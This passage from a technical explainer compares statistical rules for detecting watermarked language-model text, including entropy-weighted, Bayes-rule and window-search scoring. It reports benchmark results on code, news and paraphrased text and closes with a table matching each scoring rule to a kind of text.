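An operator can instead score the same text with many random keys and see where the real key ranks. If the text has no watermark, the real key is no more likely than any other to give a high score. If none of 1,000 random keys scores as high as the real one, the p-value is about 0.001. The model runs only once, because its probabilities do not depend on the key, but a p-value threshold of 3 in 100,000 would still require tens of thousands of keys.

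### Results on code, news and translated text

The EWD paper applied all three detectors to the same KGW text, with a gamma of 0.5 and a delta of 2. This comparison isolates the scoring rule, because SWEET's change to generation plays no part in it. The table gives the power at a false positive rate of 1%:

| Text | Plain count | SWEET's detector | EWD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, HumanEval | 33.1% | 45.5% | 46.6% |
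| Code, MBPP | 11.5% | 40.9% | 56.7% |
| News | 98.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Basketball reports | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| News, translated into French and back | 89.4% | 89.0% | 90.0% |

On MBPP, EWD detected almost five times as many programs as the plain count. Its lead over SWEET's detector on HumanEval is too small to mean much. That set has only 164 problems, so one or two human solutions determine where the 1% threshold falls. Several other weighting functions that rise with entropy also beat SWEET's detector on code, so using a range of weights seems to matter more than the exact function that sets them.

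The gain nearly vanished on the translated news. At a false positive rate of 5%, the plain count scored slightly higher than EWD, 95.0% against 94.2%. On 500 texts, the differences at the two false positive rates would be three and four texts, which could easily be chance.

Entropy weights had less room to improve detection on news, since the plain count already caught nearly every unedited text. They are also limited on any edited text, because entropy shows where the model could have placed a watermark but not where the watermark survived. The detector computes the entropy from the edited text. If the translator has put a new word at a position where many words would fit, that word gets a high weight although its colour is random.

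In the code example, suppose someone renames "result" to "answer" and the entropies stay the same. The new name still carries 39% of the total weight but is as likely to be red as green, so EWD's expected z-score falls from 1.66 to 1.00. The plain count's expected z-score stays at 0.45, because the equals sign also gets a new colour, and its chance of turning green offsets the chance that the new name is red.

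Renaming variables also weakens entropy-based rules in real programs. Lee and colleagues replaced variable names with random strings in 273 MBPP solutions. When every variable was renamed, SWEET's AUC fell to about 0.8 but stayed above KGW's. They found that variable names make up a large share of the high-entropy tokens in code. This is some of the clearest evidence that, at least in programs, a common edit changes the tokens where the watermark is strongest.

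### The cost of running a model

Computing entropy weights requires a language model, which the plain count does not. In the EWD tests, scoring a 200-token text took 0.039 seconds with the plain count and 0.083 seconds with EWD. The difference is small, but the operator also needs a graphics processor with enough memory for the model.

The entropies can be computed with a smaller model than the one that generated the text. Lee and colleagues generated code with the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and computed the entropies with the 7-billion-parameter version. Detection was only slightly worse, perhaps because the two models were trained on the same data.

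A missing prompt weakens detection more. Without the programming question, the detector's model may assign a low probability to a token to which the original model assigned a high one, or the reverse. On MBPP, replacing the real prompts with a generic one lowered EWD's F1 from 0.830 to 0.600 at a false positive rate of 5%. F1 combines the power with the share of flagged texts that are watermarked. With equal numbers of watermarked and human texts, this means power fell from 74% to about 45%. The plain count, which uses no prompt, stayed at 35%.

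A teacher usually knows the assignment question, though not the student's exact prompt. Someone checking code found on the internet usually has neither, so entropy weights will probably improve detection only modestly.

### When a predictable position is strong evidence

*Low-Entropy Watermark Detection via Bayes' Rule Derived Detector* (Huang, Su and colleagues, 2025) argues that entropy is a poor measure of how informative a token is. In its example, watermarked code tests whether a number is even with "n % 2 < 1" instead of the usual "n % 2 == 0", which gives the same answer for whole numbers. If "==" was very likely but red, and "<" was green, the unusual choice is strong evidence of a watermark. EWD gives the "<" almost no weight because the position had low entropy.

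Their detector, BRWD, compares how likely each token was with and without the watermark. Let g be the total probability of the green tokens before the bias, and let x be 1 for a green token and 0 for a red one. The score for the token is

delta × x − log(1 + (alpha − 1) g)

where alpha is exp(delta). The detector adds up these scores, which gives the logarithm of the likelihood ratio for the whole text. With a delta of 2, a single token scores:

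| Green probability before the bias | Score if green | Score if red |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | +1.94 | −0.06 |
| 0.50 | +0.57 | −1.43 |
| 0.99 | +0.01 | −1.99 |

A green token counts heavily when the model would otherwise almost certainly have written a red one. EWD would give little weight to the positions in the top and bottom rows if one token held nearly all the probability. It would also give a green and a red token at the same position scores of equal size when gamma is 0.5. BRWD distinguishes these cases because it uses the probability of the actual green list, which entropy does not measure.

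Huang and colleagues tested this on KGW text with a gamma of 0.5 and a delta of 2, using StarCoder2-7B for code and DeepSeekMath-7B for school mathematics. The power at a false positive rate of 1% was:

| Task and prompt | Plain count | EWD | BRWD |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, original prompt | 10.9% | 44.5% | 63.9% |
| HumanEval, generic prompt | 9.7% | 24.6% | 29.8% |
| MBPP, original prompt | 8.0% | 35.1% | 43.6% |
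| MBPP, generic prompt | 8.0% | 17.1% | 28.9% |
| Mathematics, original prompt | 8.0% | 52.6% | 91.0% |
| Mathematics, generic prompt | 7.1% | 11.6% | 27.3% |

BRWD had the most power in every row, but it depends even more on the prompt. In mathematics, its power fell by 64 percentage points without the prompt. Its lead also varies with the model. With the original prompt, BRWD detected 91.0% of mathematics answers from Llama 2, and EWD detected 90.4%.

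Huang and colleagues' proof that BRWD is the best possible detector assumes that unwatermarked text follows the same model's probabilities, which they acknowledge is only an approximation for human text. The approximation particularly affects false positives. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 99% and a person writes a different one. The score for that position can be as high as 1.94 or as low as −1.99, depending on how the two tokens fall on the lists. Over random keys, the score averages close to zero with a standard deviation of about 1.4, compared with about 0.04 if the person writes the expected token. Scores therefore vary much more for texts with many tokens that the model considers unlikely, and a threshold set on conventional programs could be too low for unusual ones. Ranking the real key's score against the scores of random keys on the same text avoids this problem.

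Huang and colleagues suggest that a better estimate of the human distribution would separate the two groups further. In a simulation where they knew the true distribution, the gap between the average scores grew from about 16 to 89. But such a score would also be higher for text that merely resembles the model's style. Part of the improvement would therefore come from classifying style, which can flag a person who happens to write like the model.

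BRWD's advantage over EWD also shrinks after edits. When Huang and colleagues renamed half of the variables in MBPP programs, the plain count detected 5.5% of watermarked programs at a 1% false positive rate, while EWD detected 15.9% and BRWD 14.8%. At a 5% false positive rate, BRWD still led EWD, 47.0% to 29.9%. The random names may have produced extreme scores in both watermarked and human programs, which would hurt BRWD most at a strict threshold. None of these rules is reliable on short programs edited this heavily.

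### Entropy weights for other watermarks

The idea also applies to watermarks without green lists. Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, use it with the graded scores of a Gumbel-max watermark. They weight each token's score by

w = 0.1 + 0.9 × (H − H_min) / (H_max − H_min)

where H is the entropy at the position, and H_min and H_max are the lowest and highest values in the text. Unlike EWD's weight, this one never falls to zero, so even the most predictable token counts a tenth as much as the least predictable one.

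Sander and colleagues measured how the gain depends on the size of the model that computes the entropy. A 27-billion-parameter model had written the texts:

| Model used for detection | Median p-value | Time per token | Graphics memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, equal weights | 10^−4.8 | 0.007 ms | none |
| 0.8 billion parameters, compressed | 10^−6.2 | 0.115 ms | 1.4 GB |
| 27 billion parameters | 10^−8.2 | 0.213 ms | 50.1 GB |

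The small model gave a p-value 25 times lower than equal weights did, and many operators could run one. The false positive rate stayed at or below its nominal level on a million Wikipedia passages. A small model is therefore worth trying for KGW, but these figures do not carry over, because they come from graded scores, which contain information that KGW's colours do not.

The gain is not always so large. Fernandez and colleagues had models rephrase existing documents with several watermarks, including green lists, and found "only modest gains" from scoring just the tokens above an entropy threshold. Entropy was harder to estimate in their setting because the rephrasing model had seen the original document and the detector had not. They also used a threshold instead of continuous weights.

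Google's SynthID-Text also has a weighted score, but the weights apply to layers of its sampling process. SynthID-Text chooses each token through a series of tournament rounds, or layers, and the detector looks up one keyed value for each layer. The weighted score gives earlier layers more influence because those rounds have more candidates to choose between. Every token gets the same set of layer weights, so the score does not address uneven entropy or edits.

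### Searching for the greenest passage

If someone pastes a watermarked passage into a long human document, the best weights are one inside the passage and zero outside it. The detector does not know where the passage is, so it has to search. WinMax, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced in their follow-up paper, calculates a z-score for every continuous stretch of tokens and reports the highest:

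WinMax = maximum over all i < j of (G(i, j) − gamma (j − i)) / sqrt(gamma (1 − gamma)(j − i))

G(i, j) is the number of green tokens from position i + 1 through position j. The program keeps a running total of green tokens, so it can find G(i, j) for any stretch with one subtraction. The program needs neither a language model nor the prompt.

If a document of n tokens contains a watermarked passage of m tokens, the plain count has an expected z-score of m × d / sqrt(n). A window that fits the passage exactly has an expected z-score of sqrt(m) × d, however long the document is. The window score is therefore sqrt(n/m) times as high, which is twice as high if the passage makes up 25% of the document and 3.2 times as high if it makes up 10%.

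The threshold has to rise because searching many stretches of text makes a high score by chance more likely. A document of 1,000 tokens contains about 500,000 stretches. With a gamma of 0.25, six green tokens in a row already have a z-score of 4.24. The probability of at least one such run in 1,000 unwatermarked tokens is about one in six, so WinMax would flag at least that share of human documents of this length at the usual threshold of 4. Kirchenbauer and colleagues instead set the threshold by scoring unwatermarked text. This text should be about as long as the documents being tested, since longer documents contain more stretches.

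In tests by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, WinMax clearly beat the plain z-score when only 10% of the document was watermarked. With larger watermarked shares, the two performed about equally, because the plain z-score already separated most of those documents from human text and WinMax had to clear a higher threshold. They also tested for unusually long runs of green tokens, but this did no better than the other two methods.

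An operator can reduce the penalty by searching fewer windows. Sander and colleagues use windows of 50, 100, 200 tokens and so on, and move each one along the text by half its length at a time. A 1,000-token document then has about 80 windows. A Bonferroni correction for 80 tests raises a threshold of 4 to about 4.9, whereas correcting for all 500,000 possible windows raises it to 6.4.

In the earlier example, a human document of 2,400 tokens contains a 150-token passage with a signal of 0.5. The plain count has an expected z-score of only 1.5, so at a threshold of 4 it catches under 1% of such documents. A 100-token window always fits inside the passage and has an expected score of 5.0. Searching about 190 windows raises the threshold to 5.1, so the search catches nearly half of such documents.

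For documents that may or may not contain pasted text, Sander and colleagues combine three tests: one on the whole text, one on the best window and one on several windows together. After correcting for the search over windows, they take the lowest p-value and multiply it by three. For KGW's plain count, multiplying by three has the same effect as raising the z-score threshold from 4 to 4.25, a small loss of sensitivity in exchange for also covering pasted text.

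The evaluation used 400-token watermarked answers inserted into Wikipedia text. Scoring the whole document gave a p-value below 0.01 only for documents of up to about 4,000 tokens. The combined test gave a p-value below 0.0001 even at 12,000 tokens, where the answer made up only 3.3% of the text. It also worked when the answer was split into three parts in an 8,000-token document. It failed with five parts of about 80 tokens each, because the signal in each part was too weak to make up for the search.

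### Training a classifier on local patterns

WinMax keeps only the highest window score. Mansouri, Marvania and Safikhani (2026), in *Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text*, train a classifier on the pattern of scores across all the windows, and on how that pattern changes when another model paraphrases the text. Their detector works as follows:

1. It slides a 50-token window along the text, ten tokens at a time, and calculates a z-score for each window.
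2. It summarises the windows in 20 statistics. These cover the average, spread and shape of the z-scores, the correlation between nearby windows, and the longest runs of green tokens.
3. It has a language model paraphrase the text at least once and scores the windows of each new version. For every window position, it calculates the standard deviation of the z-scores across the versions. These values are the Pattern Stability Score.
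4. A classifier that combines many decision trees turns the statistics and stability scores into a verdict. It learns from examples of human and watermarked text.

The main test used 1,500-token texts from Llama-3-8B, with a gamma of 0.25 and a delta of 1.5, and passages from human-written books. Mistral-7B paraphrased every text up to eight times in succession before detection:

| Scoring rule | AUC, one round | AUC, eight rounds | Power, one round | Power, eight rounds |
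|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain z-score | 0.742 | 0.668 | 42% | 24% |
| WinMax | 0.821 | 0.723 | – | – |
| 20 window statistics | 0.881 | 0.786 | 65% | 43% |
| Statistics and stability scores | 0.961 | 0.912 | 84% | 64% |

The power figures, which are for a false positive rate of 1%, are a fairer comparison than the AUCs, because the baseline in the AUC comparison is a yes-or-no decision at a z-score of 4. Such a decision discards the ranking of texts on each side of the threshold, which can lower the baseline's AUC considerably.

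The baseline also seems poorly calibrated. For a yes-or-no decision, an AUC of 0.668 means the power exceeds the false positive rate by about 34 percentage points. But at a false positive rate of 1%, the reported power was only 24%. If both figures come from the same texts, a threshold of 4 must have flagged more than 1% of the human passages, over 300 times the nominal rate. Repeated phrases could explain part of such an excess.

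Despite an AUC of 0.912, the detector missed 36% of the watermarked texts when it flagged one human text in 100. Mansouri and colleagues held back 300 human passages for testing, so three texts determine the threshold for that 1% false positive rate. Performance at one in 30,000, the nominal rate for a z-score of 4, is unknown.

Mansouri and colleagues argue that a watermark keeps the window scores steady from one paraphrase to the next. But a human-written token also keeps its colour if paraphrasing leaves it and its context unchanged. If Mistral rewrites old books more thoroughly than it rewrites Llama's prose, the stability scores could partly reflect the style of the text. Scoring the same texts with the wrong key would show how much of the gain comes from the watermark, since a wrong key removes the watermark signal but leaves the style unchanged.

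Performance also depended on the paraphraser. When Gemma-7B rewrote the text, the full detector's AUC was 0.835 after one round and 0.729 after seven. A classifier trained on books and tested on news had an AUC of 0.838 after eight rounds. When 20% of the content was edited manually, the AUC was 0.918, compared with 0.627 for the plain baseline.

Eight rounds are more than most people would use. A similarity measure fell from 0.92 after one round to 0.68 after eight, so the last versions had lost much of the original content. The results for one to three rounds are more relevant in practice.

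Computing the 20 window statistics alone takes up to about three seconds for a 1,500-token text and needs no paraphrase. Adding one paraphrase brings the total to 20 to 35 seconds, and a full chain takes two to four minutes. The fastest version gives much of the improvement in power after one round, so it is a reasonable starting point for screening long texts.

### Matching the rule to the text

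An operator should choose the scoring rule before looking at the result. Running several rules on a text and reporting the strongest result raises the false positive rate, unless the threshold accounts for all of them. Every rule should also skip repeated n-grams.

The plain count of green tokens is the natural choice for ordinary prose when the detector has no access to a language model. If edits are spread throughout the text, testing a longer text usually improves detection more than changing the formula. The plain count also has an exact p-value, which matters when a wrong verdict could harm someone.

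| Text and edits | Scoring rule | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Prose, unedited or with edits spread throughout | Plain count | Enough text to allow for the edits |
| Prose, fully paraphrased | Plain count for individual verdicts; window statistics for screening | At least 1,000 tokens, and a threshold measured on similar human text |
| Code or mathematics, unedited, prompt available | BRWD, or EWD as a simpler alternative | A model close to the one that wrote the text |
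| Code or mathematics, unedited, prompt missing | BRWD or EWD with a generic prompt | Much lower power; a negative result means little |
| Code with renamed variables | EWD or BRWD | Power may be under 20% at a false positive rate of 1% |
| One or a few watermarked passages in a long human document | Window search together with the plain count | A higher threshold, and passages of at least 100 tokens or so |
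| Any text when the detector cannot run a model | Plain count, with a window search for long documents | Thresholds fixed in advance |
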